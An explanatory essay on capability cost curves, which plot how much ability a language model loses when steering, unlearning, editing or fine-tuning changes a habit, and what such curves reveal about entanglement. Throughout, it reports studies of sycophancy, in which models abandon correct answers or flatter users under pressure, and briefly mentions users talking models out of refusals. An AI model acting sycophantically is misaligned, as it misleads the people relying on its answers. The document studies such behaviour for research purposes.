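# Capability cost curves: what changing a language model's behavior costs, and what the cost says about entanglement

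## Knowledge, dispositions and four ways to change a model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers often want to change a model's habits after training, for instance to make it agree less readily with its users. Such changes tend to weaken abilities that the developers didn't intend to affect. A capability cost curve plots that loss against the amount of behavioral change, and some researchers read these curves as evidence about whether a model's knowledge can be separated from its habits.

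Sycophancy, a well-studied habit of this kind, means putting a user's approval ahead of the truth. The working definition in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) covers both flattering mediocre work and giving way under pressure. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how models give way under pressure. They asked Llama-2-13B Chat, an open model from Meta, a set of questions and replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of the questions and changed 81.11% of its correct answers to wrong ones. They then trained it for 120 steps on dialogues in which the assistant stands by a correct answer and apologizes only for a wrong one. Afterwards the model kept 84.06% of its correct answers, up from 18.89%, but its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, fell from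 33.89% to 25.32%.

Arithmetic performance may have fallen because the model uses the same machinery for arithmetic as for giving way to users, so that nobody can weaken one without weakening the other. Or the training may have been imprecise. It adjusted all 13 billion of the model's parameters to change one habit, and may have damaged arithmetic unnecessarily.

A further experiment by the same researchers suggests that the loss in arithmetic came from clumsy training. They started again from the original model with the same dialogues, but let training alter only 64 small components, about 168 million parameters. This version kept its correct answers slightly more often (86.72%), and its GSM8K score rose to 35.48%, so the loss was avoidable. The rise itself is less trustworthy, because the dialogues drew on two sets of mathematics questions and may just have given the model some practice.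 The narrower training still reduced the number of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 38 to 34 out of 164.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is what a model can do when someone sets it to the task. A disposition is a tendency to act one way rather than another when the model could do either. The sycophancy test separates the two fairly well. A correct first answer shows that the model can answer correctly, and its answer after the challenge shows whether it tends to keep that answer.

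Test scores measure a capability only indirectly, however, and a score can collapse for reasons other than a loss of the capability. When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral-7B, another open model, on the same kind of dialogue, its accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 65.76% to 8.21%. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that had lost every relevant fact could still get about half of them right by guessing. Much of the fall is therefore probably a failure to answer in the form that the scoring required.

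Calibrated hedging is harder to classify as a capability or a disposition. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) write that an assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Later training might make a model sound more confident without changing the quality of its factual answers, so that its stated confidence no longer matches its accuracy. This is a change in disposition if the model still has an accurate internal estimate of its reliability but doesn't express it, and a loss of capability if the estimate is gone. The transcript looks the same in both cases. Askell and colleagues say their own honesty test measures accuracy together with a preference for humble phrasing and an unwillingness to give inaccurate information, so it also mixes capability with disposition.

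Refusing a dangerous chemistry question involves a disposition, since the model could answer and does not, but it also depends on knowledge. Askell and colleagues want an assistant to recognize disguised requests for harmful help, and recognizing a disguised chemistry question takes some knowledge of chemistry. A model that knew less would therefore be worse at refusing. Refusals also complicate scoring, because a cautious model that declines questions on a chemistry exam loses marks even though it still has the knowledge. A model from which the developers had removed the chemistry might produce much the same non-answers. The difference between the two models matters greatly to anyone worried about users who talk models out of refusing, since persuasion can't elicit knowledge a model doesn't have.

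Even giving way to a user involves some skill. A model that never yields will also ignore a user who is right, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that methods for suppressing sycophancy can cause this kind of problem. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) argues that adjusting a hard calculation to fit a user's wrong hint is itself difficult. GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, went along with wrong hints on 24–32% of easier problems and on none of the hard ones. Researchers who report a capability cost therefore have to specify which scores they count as capability, and for some behaviors that is a judgment call.

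A disposition is separable from capabilities if some intervention of a stated class changes it and leaves the capabilities as they were. It is entangled with them to the degree that interventions of that class cannot change it without changing the capabilities too. A developer who finds a bad disposition in a finished model can correct it without weakening the model if it is separable. If it is entangled, the developer must accept a weaker model or train a new one on different data. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) calls retraining from scratch computationally prohibitive for modern language models.

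The lost capability is called the alignment tax or safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea. The term was used broadly and sometimes still is. The *Alignment Tax* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. Askell and colleagues tested for a tax in the narrower sense, in which an aligned model performs worse than a raw one. They ran programming tests on their models with and without a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen polite and helpful conversations. The smaller models did worse with the prompt, but the two largest did better, so they write of alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes. They cautioned that more intensive interventions than a prompt might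 still reduce performance. The concern behind the term is that developers have a reason to skip alignment if it makes their models perform worse.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text.

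The computation runs through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B. At each token position the model carries along a vector, in that model a list of 4,096 numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream, the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's computation. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The 64 components in the sycophancy experiment were attention heads. The simplest mechanical reason to expect side effects is that every layer adds to the same vector, so later layers receive the sum of everything before them and a change to that sum can affect them all.

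After the last layer the model turns the vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. KL divergence measures how far an intervention has moved these next-token probabilities. With $p$ for the original model's distribution and $q$ for the altered model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

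where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. Suppose the original model, after a challenge from the user, gives 0.8 to "Apologies" and 0.2 to "Yes", and the altered model gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.8 log(1.6) + 0.2 log(0.4), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number (here 0.22). Chen and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and got 0.0476 after training all of Llama-2-13B's weights, against 0.0026 after training the chosen heads. A divergence of a given size may come from damage, from an improvement or from a mere change of tone, so it measures how much a model changed and cannot replace a test of what the model can still do.

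### Four kinds of intervention

Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In the contrastive version, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes in detail, the researcher takes $N$ questions and completes each one twice, once with an answer that shows the behavior and once with an answer that shows the opposite. For each completion the researcher records the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the position of the answer, $h^+$ for the first and $h^-$ for the second. The steering vector is the mean difference, and steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream as the model writes its reply:

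$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^+_{i,\ell} - h^-_{i,\ell}\right), \qquad x'_\ell = x_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha$ strengthens the behavior, a negative one should weaken it, and zero gives back the original model. Raj also rescales the vectors within a layer to a common length, so that $\alpha$ is comparable across behaviors. The subtraction removes what the two completions share, such as the topic of the question, but it keeps any regular difference between them, including differences other than the target behavior. Sycophantic answers tend to express agreement, so a vector meant for sycophancy could partly be a vector for the answer "Agree". *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a test with the answer options in reverse order to distinguish the two.

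Unlearning has a different target, because here the thing to change is itself a piece of knowledge. The developer wants the model to behave as if it had never seen certain training examples, such as private data or copyrighted text. Those examples form the forget set, and a retain set holds data on which performance should stay the same. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make a combined loss as small as possible:

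$$\min_\theta \; L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The simplest forget loss is the log-probability that the model assigns to the forgotten text, which training pushes down. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that this loss has no natural stopping point and that continued training can quickly spoil the model's behavior elsewhere. A later variant, negative preference optimization, weakens the push once the text has become much less likely than it was under the original model. For the retain loss, developers typically use either the KL divergence from the original model on the retain set or the ordinary next-token prediction loss on that set. Both forget losses specify what should become less likely, but not what the model should produce instead.

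Editing makes a small change to the weights at a chosen spot, and the editor can often compute the change directly instead of training towards it. Facts are a common target, and a common spot is the MLP, where, according to work that Chen and colleagues cite, models store much of their factual knowledge. One weight matrix $W$ in an MLP turns an input vector $k$, which might stand for a certain city, into an output $Wk$. To make the same input yield a new output $u$, the editor can replace $W$ with

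$$W' = W + \frac{(u - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $u$. The edit doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to $k$, but it changes the output for every other input in proportion to that input's overlap with $k$, so correcting one fact can alter related ones. Finding where to edit is a separate problem. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a prompt in which the user agrees, and recorded how far the score for an apology fell. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) searches at the level of single neurons, the small units that make up an MLP.

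Targeted fine-tuning continues the model's training on material chosen for one behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample responses, as in the sycophancy dialogues. Preference-based methods use pairs of responses and make the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The grader is often another model trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. It gives each response a score $r$, and its training, in the form that Askell and colleagues use, lowers $\log(1 + e^{r_{\mathrm{bad}} - r_{\mathrm{good}}})$, which shrinks as the good response's score rises relative to the bad one's. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the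 Alignment Tax?*, treats this divergence as a budget for how far the model may move. The choice of method can also affect how much the behavior changes. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports larger reductions in sycophancy from reinforcement learning than from supervised training.

Any of these methods can also be run through a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, which leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. Chen and colleagues also trained a rank-16 adapter on the sycophancy dialogues. The model's GSM8K score rose to 37.91%, and it kept its correct answers 79.66%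 of the time, slightly less often than after training all the weights. The rank limits how many independent directions the change to a matrix can have but not the size of the change, so a long or aggressive LoRA run can still move a model far from where it started.

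## What a capability cost curve can and cannot prove

Every intervention described above has a setting for its strength, such as a steering coefficient or a number of training steps. This setting is the dose, $d$, and a dose of zero leaves the model as it was. Let $b(d)$ be the model's score on the target behavior, counted so that higher is what the developer wants, and $a(d)$ its score on a capability test. The behavioral gain and the capability cost are then

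$$B(d) = b(d) - b(0), \qquad C(d) = a(0) - a(d)$$

and the capability cost curve consists of the points $(B(d), C(d))$ for all doses from zero upwards. It starts at the origin. A negative cost means that the capability score rose.

Neither axis shows the dose, because the doses of different methods have no common unit. A steering coefficient of 2, for example, can't be compared with 200 training steps. Even with a single method, doses aren't comparable across models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered models stored at different levels of numerical precision and compared them at equal behavioral effect. For each version, they found the coefficient that moved the behavior a set fraction of the way to its extreme, and measured the cost as the accuracy lost between coefficient zero and that point.

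Measured curves can flatten or have gaps. *CANS* (2026), which steers individual neurons under a limit on side effects, reports that loosening the limit did not always reduce hallucination further in the model Qwen3. Beyond such a point, side effects can keep growing with no further gain. Bhandari and Wade also steered models towards shorter reasoning. The reasoning became 12–30% shorter, depending on the model, before the outputs abruptly failed, which leaves a gap in the curve.

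### A worked example

Suppose a developer tries two ways of making a model less sycophantic. In the invented numbers below, gain is the increase in how often the model keeps a correct answer under pressure, and cost is the drop in its arithmetic score, both in percentage points.

| Dose | Steering: gain | Steering: cost | Adapter: gain | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
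| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 26 | 15 | 40 | 9 |

Each pair of columns gives the curve for one method. The steering curve bends back at the end, where dose 4 reduces capability more than dose 3 but changes the behavior less.

The frontier takes the cheapest option at each level of gain, whichever method supplies it. For a set of methods $M$ and a required gain $g$,

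$$F_M(g) = \min\{\,C_m(d) : m \in M,\; B_m(d) \ge g\,\}$$

Here, steering produces a gain of 20 with a loss of 3 capability points. The adapter produces a gain of 30 with a loss of 5 points, and a gain of 40 with a loss of 9. Adding a third method could only lower the frontier or leave it unchanged.

The slope at the origin is the cost per unit of gain for a very small gain, or the limit of $C(d)/B(d)$ as the dose $d$ approaches zero. Judging by the lowest measured dose, it is about 0.1 for steering and 0.3 for the adapter. These estimates are rough because a curve can bend before the first measured dose. Some mathematical theories predict that the slope at the origin is exactly zero and that the cost near it grows as the square of the gain.

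A developer with a fixed tolerance for damage will care more about the gain available within a capability budget $\varepsilon$:

$$G_m(\varepsilon) = \max\{\,B_m(d) : C_m(d) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

If a developer accepts a loss of up to 3 points, steering gives a gain of 20 and the adapter 10. If the limit is 5 points, steering still gives 20 but the adapter gives 30. A developer with the 5-point limit who chose by the slope at the origin would therefore wrongly pick steering.

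Raj's "behavior–capability frontier" is the budgeted gain of a single method. Raj picks a layer only for its effect on behavior, tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2, including zero, and keeps the one with the largest gain whose loss stays within the budget on each of three protected tests, even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. With a budget of one percentage point, the selected coefficient was zero in 32 of 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction. These zeros may not reflect widespread entanglement. Raj warns that such a strict budget is sensitive to sampling error, and a layer chosen with capability in mind might have allowed a larger gain within the budget.

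### From a steep curve to entanglement

Suppose the developer in the example had tried only steering, and had seen arithmetic fall by 8 points for a gain of 28. To conclude that sycophancy is entangled with arithmetic in this model, the developer needs all of the following premises:

1. The arithmetic score fell by 8 points when the model became less sycophantic by 28.
2. The lower score reflects weaker arithmetic, and the new replies reflect a changed disposition.
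3. No other setting of the same method achieves that gain for much less.
4. No other method in the stated class of interventions does so either.
5. The class is a sensible one, so that the failure of all its members is a fact about the model.

The curve supplies only premise 1. Premise 2 would be false if the model failed to follow the answer format, as probably happened on StrategyQA. Premise 3 is doubtful whenever the researcher has fixed some settings in advance, as Raj did with the layer. Premise 4 is false in the example, since the adapter gains 30 while losing 5 points.

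Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because of the logical form of the claim. For a class of interventions $K$, a required gain $g$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the two hypotheses are

$$\text{separable:}\quad \exists\, i \in K \;\text{ with }\; B(i) \ge g \;\text{ and }\; C(i) \le \varepsilon$$

$$\text{entangled:}\quad \forall\, i \in K, \;\; B(i) \ge g \;\Rightarrow\; C(i) > \varepsilon$$

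Separability needs one example. Entanglement is a claim about every member of the class, including interventions that nobody has invented yet. If $C^*_K(g)$ is the intrinsic cost, the lowest that any member of $K$ can reach, and researchers have tried only the methods in a subset $M$, then

$$C^*_K(g) \le F_M(g)$$

A measured frontier is an upper bound on the intrinsic cost. The difference is crudeness, and we can't infer its size from the shape of the curve. In the example, the intrinsic cost of a gain of 20 could be the full 3 points, zero, or even negative. The bound can be very loose. In the sycophancy experiments by Chen and colleagues, the arithmetic loss disappeared when they trained only a few attention heads.

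A steep curve is still some evidence of entanglement if many different methods have failed to produce a shallower one, because their failure suggests that no method can. Ten steering methods that all add a fixed vector to one layer are too similar to provide much of this evidence.

A point with little capability loss is much stronger evidence, but it also needs premise 2, and the capability test may miss the damage. Bhandari and Wade steered models at the last token position only and found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed flat at every dose. The model answers each MMLU question in a single step, so the steering was applied only once per question. When they steered at all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. The flat result had mainly shown that MMLU was insensitive to last-position steering. Raj's settings for a three-point budget passed their protected tests,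 but accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of those tests, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. The GSM8K sample was small (64 questions), and only 14 of the 56 conditions showed a clear decrease, but the average drop is far outside the budget. A point with little measured loss therefore proves separability only for the capabilities tested, at the gain reached.

Comparing quite different methods can also show that one of them is crude. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared steering a model's internal features with asking for the behavior in a prompt. It attributes the lost accuracy mainly to the way steering intervenes on activations, and much less to the behaviors themselves. Strictly, a prompt falls outside the class because it isn't an edit to activations, but it affects the output only through them. If a prompt produces the behavior and the model stays accurate, then activations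 that combine the two must exist, though a steering method may or may not be able to produce them.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose an output filter sits between a sycophantic model and its users. Whenever the model withdraws an answer under pressure, the filter discards the reply and repeats the original answer. Users see no capitulation and the arithmetic score is unchanged, so the cost curve is flat. It would be equally flat for any model, however entangled, because the filter doesn't change the model. The class of interventions must therefore be limited to changes to activations or weights.

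Even that restriction doesn't fully rule out filters. An adapter with enough capacity, placed in the last few layers, could learn to recognize a withdrawal and overwrite it without changing the sycophantic computation in earlier layers. That may not matter to a developer who only wants better replies, but it should concern anyone worried about users finding a way around the filter.

**Unlimited retraining.** If the developer can change every weight, with unlimited data and computing power, the class contains every model of the same architecture. If any of them combines the old capabilities with the new disposition, the developer can turn the present model into that one, and the intrinsic cost is zero. Almost every disposition is then separable from almost every capability, and the result doesn't depend on the starting model. Retraining could even erase the model's ability to do arithmetic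 and then teach it again.

Research on interpreting neural networks has a similar problem. To show that a network implements some algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and check that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the matching variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps fitted perfectly even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but assumes that networks encode information linearly.

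The parallel is only partial, since such a map interprets a network while retraining changes it, but it suggests where a bound on the class could come from. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that the trivial maps still give perfect control over the network, so they have to be excluded for some other reason. Retraining also controls behavior perfectly well, so the case for excluding it has to be that it costs too much or that the resulting model is no longer the same one in any useful sense. Researchers can set such limits as a maximum rank for the adapter, a maximum KL divergence from the original, or a ban on training data that teaches the tested capability, though any single limit is somewhat arbitrary. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, so the complexity a map needed was itself informative. By analogy,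 reporting how the lowest known cost falls as the class widens may be more useful than defending one boundary.

A modular model and an entangled one can have the same cost curve. Suppose the modular model uses 100 neurons for arithmetic and a different 100 for giving way to users, and the researcher's tool weakens all 200 by the same fraction $d$. In the entangled model, the same 100 neurons do both jobs, and the best possible tool weakens exactly those neurons by $d$. If the gain is $40d$ points and the cost is $20d$ in both models, both curves are the line $C = B/2$. A more selective tool could get the full 40-point gain in the modular model without harming arithmetic, while no tool could do so in the entangled one. These two experiments can't reveal that difference, however many values of $d$ the researcher tests. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* makes a similar point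 about a simple electrical system, that damaging a modular system piece by piece will typically not reveal its modules.

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, show what psychologists can learn from plotting two measures of performance against each other. When a single internal quantity varies, the points fall on a single curve, and when two vary independently, the points can spread over an area. Varying only the dose of one method produces a curve in either case, so a neat line from one method is no evidence of a shared mechanism. If a researcher also varies the method, the layer and the training data, and all the points still fall on the line $C = B/2$, that is some evidence that one internal quantity governs both scores, though one point well below the line is enough to refute that claim.

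Ashby and Bamber stress that the number of quantities that vary doesn't tell us the number of underlying systems. Their example is a cannonball, whose flight depends on two quantities, its horizontal and vertical speed at the muzzle. One observer may see a single process governed by Newton's laws. Another may see two processes, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third may also see two, but divide them into vertical and horizontal motion. All three views are reasonable because "process" has no exact meaning here.

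### The comparison with brain lesions

Neuropsychologists study which abilities a brain injury impairs and which it spares to infer how the healthy mind is organized, and they have argued for decades about what this evidence shows. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the standard reason for distrusting cases in which two abilities fail together: the two may depend on separate components that lie close to each other in the brain, so that one injury usually hits both. Similarly, an imprecise method for changing one behavior of a language model can damage another, even if the two depend on separate components.

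Inferring separate components is also risky when one ability fails and the other survives. Davies repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that there are two reading systems, because rare words are harder and suffer first when a single system weakens. Similarly, if a cost curve shows that scores on an easy test hold up as an intervention reduces sycophancy, the test may depend little on the machinery that the intervention damaged. A harder test of the same capability would help check for this.

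Neuropsychologists therefore prefer a double dissociation, a pair of patients with opposite patterns. Patient HM had a normal short-term memory but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Patient KF, given two digits, could repeat only the first, yet formed long-term memories normally. HM must also do better than KF on the short-term task and worse on the long-term one. Otherwise, light damage to a single system in one patient and heavy damage to it in the other might explain both patterns. For a language model, the counterpart would be one intervention that removes sycophancy but spares arithmetic and another that does the reverse, and a capability cost curve tests only for the first.

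Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the machinery is separate. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical differences. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network with no modules at all that shows the effect. It repeatedly computes

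$$x_{n+1} = \lambda\, x_n (1 - x_{n-1})$$

and a plot of successive values forms a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if it is above. The network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops, and spreads the calculation over groups of units that all take part in both. Damage changes the overall feedback, which amounts to multiplying $\lambda$. A factor of 0.95 turns 2.05 into about 1.95, so the network can no longer draw loops but still draws spirals. A factor of 1.05 does the reverse. Ganis and Chater concede that one such network doesn't show that distributed systems in general behave this way.

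Davies responds to examples like these by treating a double dissociation as evidence of separate components, not proof. It supports separate components when they explain the pattern better than the alternatives do, as they did with KF, whose memory should have been impossible under the leading theory of the time. A developer usually doesn't need to show that components are separate. If an intervention reliably removes sycophancy and preserves arithmetic ability, it hardly matters whether the two share 1% of their machinery or 99%.

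### Entanglement, overlap and correlation

Entanglement, as used here, is a claim about what interventions can do. Researchers also use the word, or a similar one, for two kinds of evidence that don't come from trying to change one thing while keeping the other.

A researcher can measure the overlap between two traits by computing the cosine of the angle between their steering vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Raj's tests on pairs of behaviors, this overlap was a weak predictor of how much steering one behavior changed the other. Across 1,176 measurements on four models, the cosine had a modest rank correlation with the change (0.290). When Raj compared only the sizes of the overlap and the effect, ignoring their signs, the correlation was close to zero (0.042). Raj's pairs were all dispositions, so the result may not apply to a disposition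 and a capability. But it is a good reason not to infer a capability cost from the cosine. Later layers may ignore an overlap, or may combine signals that were at right angles when the researcher measured them.

Two behaviors can be correlated across models without being entangled within any of them. Suppose that among fifty models, those better at mathematics also flatter users more. Perhaps mathematical skill and flattery rely on shared mechanisms. Or perhaps the companies that spend most on mathematical training also spend most on training their models to please users, in which case a developer could remove the flattery from any of these models without affecting its mathematical skill.

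## Mathematical models of the curve's shape

Some researchers have tried to derive the shape of the curve from assumptions about how language models work. If we knew what shape to expect when a disposition and a capability are unrelated, measuring a different shape would be evidence that they are connected.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyze steering that adds a vector of length $r$, the norm, at each of several layers. Their behavior score $b$ is the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Their measure of capability, which they call helpfulness, is the probability $P$ of the correct answer to a question. They make three assumptions:

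1. The resulting change in the last layer has length $\lambda r$, in proportion to the norm.
2. On questions about the behavior, each unit of that change raises the logit of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least a margin $\Delta$.
3. On unrelated questions, each unit of that change shifts the logits of the likeliest answers at random, with variance $\sigma^2$. It is as likely to favor a wrong answer as the right one.

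The first theorem follows from assumptions 1 and 2. If $b_0$ is the score without steering, then

$$b(r) \;\ge\; \tanh\left(\Delta\lambda\, r + \operatorname{artanh} b_0\right)$$

The tanh function is S-shaped, with a nearly straight middle and an upper limit of 1. (The proof in the appendix actually gives $\Delta\lambda/2$, which changes the slope but not the shape.) A model that starts close to −1 is on the flat lower part of the S. At $b_0 = -0.95$ the bound initially rises about eight times more slowly than at $b_0 = -0.5$, so steering may reduce capability somewhat before it has much effect on behavior.

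The second theorem follows from assumptions 1 and 3. For most questions,

$$P(r) \;\le\; \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 r^2\right)}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability without steering, $k$ combines $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ with a factor that depends on the question, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how loose the bound is. Near zero the bound falls with the square of the norm.

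A small example shows why the loss in accuracy grows roughly with the square of the shift. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the correct one of two options, and steering raises the log-odds of the correct option by 1 on half of such questions and lowers them by 1 on the other half. The average probability of a correct answer falls to 86.4%, a loss of 3.6 points. If the shifts are twice as large, it falls to 76.7%, a loss of 13.3 points. The effects of small shifts up and down nearly cancel, and the remaining loss grows roughly fourfold when the shift doubles.

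When behavior rises linearly with the steering norm and capability falls quadratically, the average capability loss per point of behavior gained depends on how much behavior the developer wants. Suppose steering gains 10 points of behavior per unit of norm and loses 1 point of capability per unit of norm squared. The curve is then $C = B^2/100$, where $C$ is the capability lost and $B$ is the behavior gained. A gain of 10 points takes a norm of 1 and loses 1 point of capability, an average of 0.1 per point gained. A gain of 30 points takes a norm of 3 and loses 9 points, an average of 0.3. Two studies of the same method could therefore report average losses that differ by a factor of three just because one of them steered harder.

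The theorems don't prove that real cost curves look like this, because each bounds its quantity from only one side. The gain could arrive at a smaller norm than the first theorem guarantees, and the loss could be larger than the second requires. The second bound is also loose at small norms. Wolf and colleagues found $a$ to be at most 0.5. With $a = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$, the bound stays above the unsteered probability until the norm reaches about 2.8, so below that norm the theorem is compatible with no loss.

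The case for the quadratic shape rests on experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B away from racist and harmful answers, and its chat version towards them. They measured helpfulness on MMLU questions in law, genetics and computer science, and repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. As steering varied, behavior followed an S-shaped curve, and helpfulness followed a roughly parabolic one that peaked near zero steering. At a steering norm of 2.5, the behavior score had changed sign but the loss of helpfulness was still moderate. The Llama 2 chat model's HumanEval scores also peaked near zero and fell on both sides.

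They also checked the assumptions. The shifts in the logits of the ten likeliest answers were approximately normal, and their spread grew linearly with the norm, as assumption 3 requires. The fitted constants matched the measured ones less well. Fitting the behavior curves required $\Delta\lambda$ between 0.5 and 3, whereas direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. For $k$, the fits gave 0.33 to 0.66 and the measurements 0.1 to 0.4. So the theory described the shape of these curves but didn't predict their steepness. Part of the agreement on behavior also came from averaging over requests. For harmful requests, the researchers took only the model's most likely answer, which flips from refusal to compliance all at once, and the curve rose gradually because the 100 requests flipped at different norms.

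Assumption 3 matters most for entanglement because under it the behavior is unrelated to the questions in the capability test. A quadratic cost can therefore appear even when the behavior and the capability share no machinery. If steering systematically disfavored correct answers, the loss would also have a linear term, and the cost curve would have a positive slope at the origin.

### The angle between safety and capability

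Young's geometric theory has such a linear term. It describes an intervention as a displacement of the activations at one layer, with a length of at most $R$, the budget that the KL penalty sets. The safety gain $s$ is the displacement's component along a unit vector $v$, the safety direction. The capability change $k$ is its component along another unit vector $c$, the direction in which the capability score rises fastest. A positive $k$ is an improvement, so the capability cost is $-k$.

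Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $v$ and $c$. The safety direction then has a component $\cos\varphi$ along $c$ and $\sin\varphi$ at right angles to it. A displacement that changes capability by $k$ has at most $\sqrt{R^2-k^2}$ of its length left for the perpendicular part, so the largest safety gain is

$$s = k\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi\,\sqrt{R^2 - k^2}$$

This is Young's frontier. The tax rate is the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto the capability direction, or onto the space that several capability directions span. For one capability it is $\tau = \cos^2\varphi$. With a budget of 1, two different angles give:

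| Angle | Tax rate | Largest safety gain | Capability change at that gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 |

The tax rate is the same in both rows because squaring the cosine removes its sign, even though capability improves in one row and deteriorates in the other at the largest safety gain. The rate measures how strongly safety and capability are coupled, but not whether the largest safety gain would reduce capability. A developer can use it to calculate how much safety gain to give up to hold capability fixed, since the remaining gain is $R\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

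Young's definition, however, adds that at a rate of 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss", which is true at 180° but not at 0°. At 0° the rate is also 1, but the frontier reduces to $s = k$, so safety and capability rise together. Young calls this case a tradeoff too, though under a later result, called "negative tax", improving a capability can add to safety. The missing sign also undermines one of the theory's main predictions, that tasks with higher tax rates will degrade more in alignment training. By Young's equations, the two tasks in the table should move in opposite directions.

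In this model, a cost curve depends strongly on the choice of direction. At 120°, a developer who always pushes straight along $v$ loses half a unit of capability per unit of safety at every dose, so the curve is a straight line. A developer who can choose the direction gains the first 0.87 units of safety without losing any capability. Raising the gain to 0.96 reduces capability by 0.25 units, and the last 0.04 reduces it by another 0.25. If the limit on the intervention's size were slightly larger (1.15), the developer could gain the full unit of safety with no capability loss. Unless the tax rate is exactly 1, any capability loss in this model comes from that limit.

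Young gets a straight line where Wolf and colleagues get a parabola because Young defines the capability direction as the gradient of the capability score with respect to the activations, divided by the gradient's length. Young says that this direction is well defined for any differentiable score, but at an optimum the gradient is zero and the direction is undefined. Near an optimum the direction is defined, but the formula ignores how small the gradient is. If the gradient has a length of 0.01, a displacement of length 1 at 120° to it lowers the real score by only 0.005 to first order, while Young's formula gives −0.5. Most of the actual loss would then come from the curvature of the score, which Young's theory leaves out and which gives a quadratic cost.

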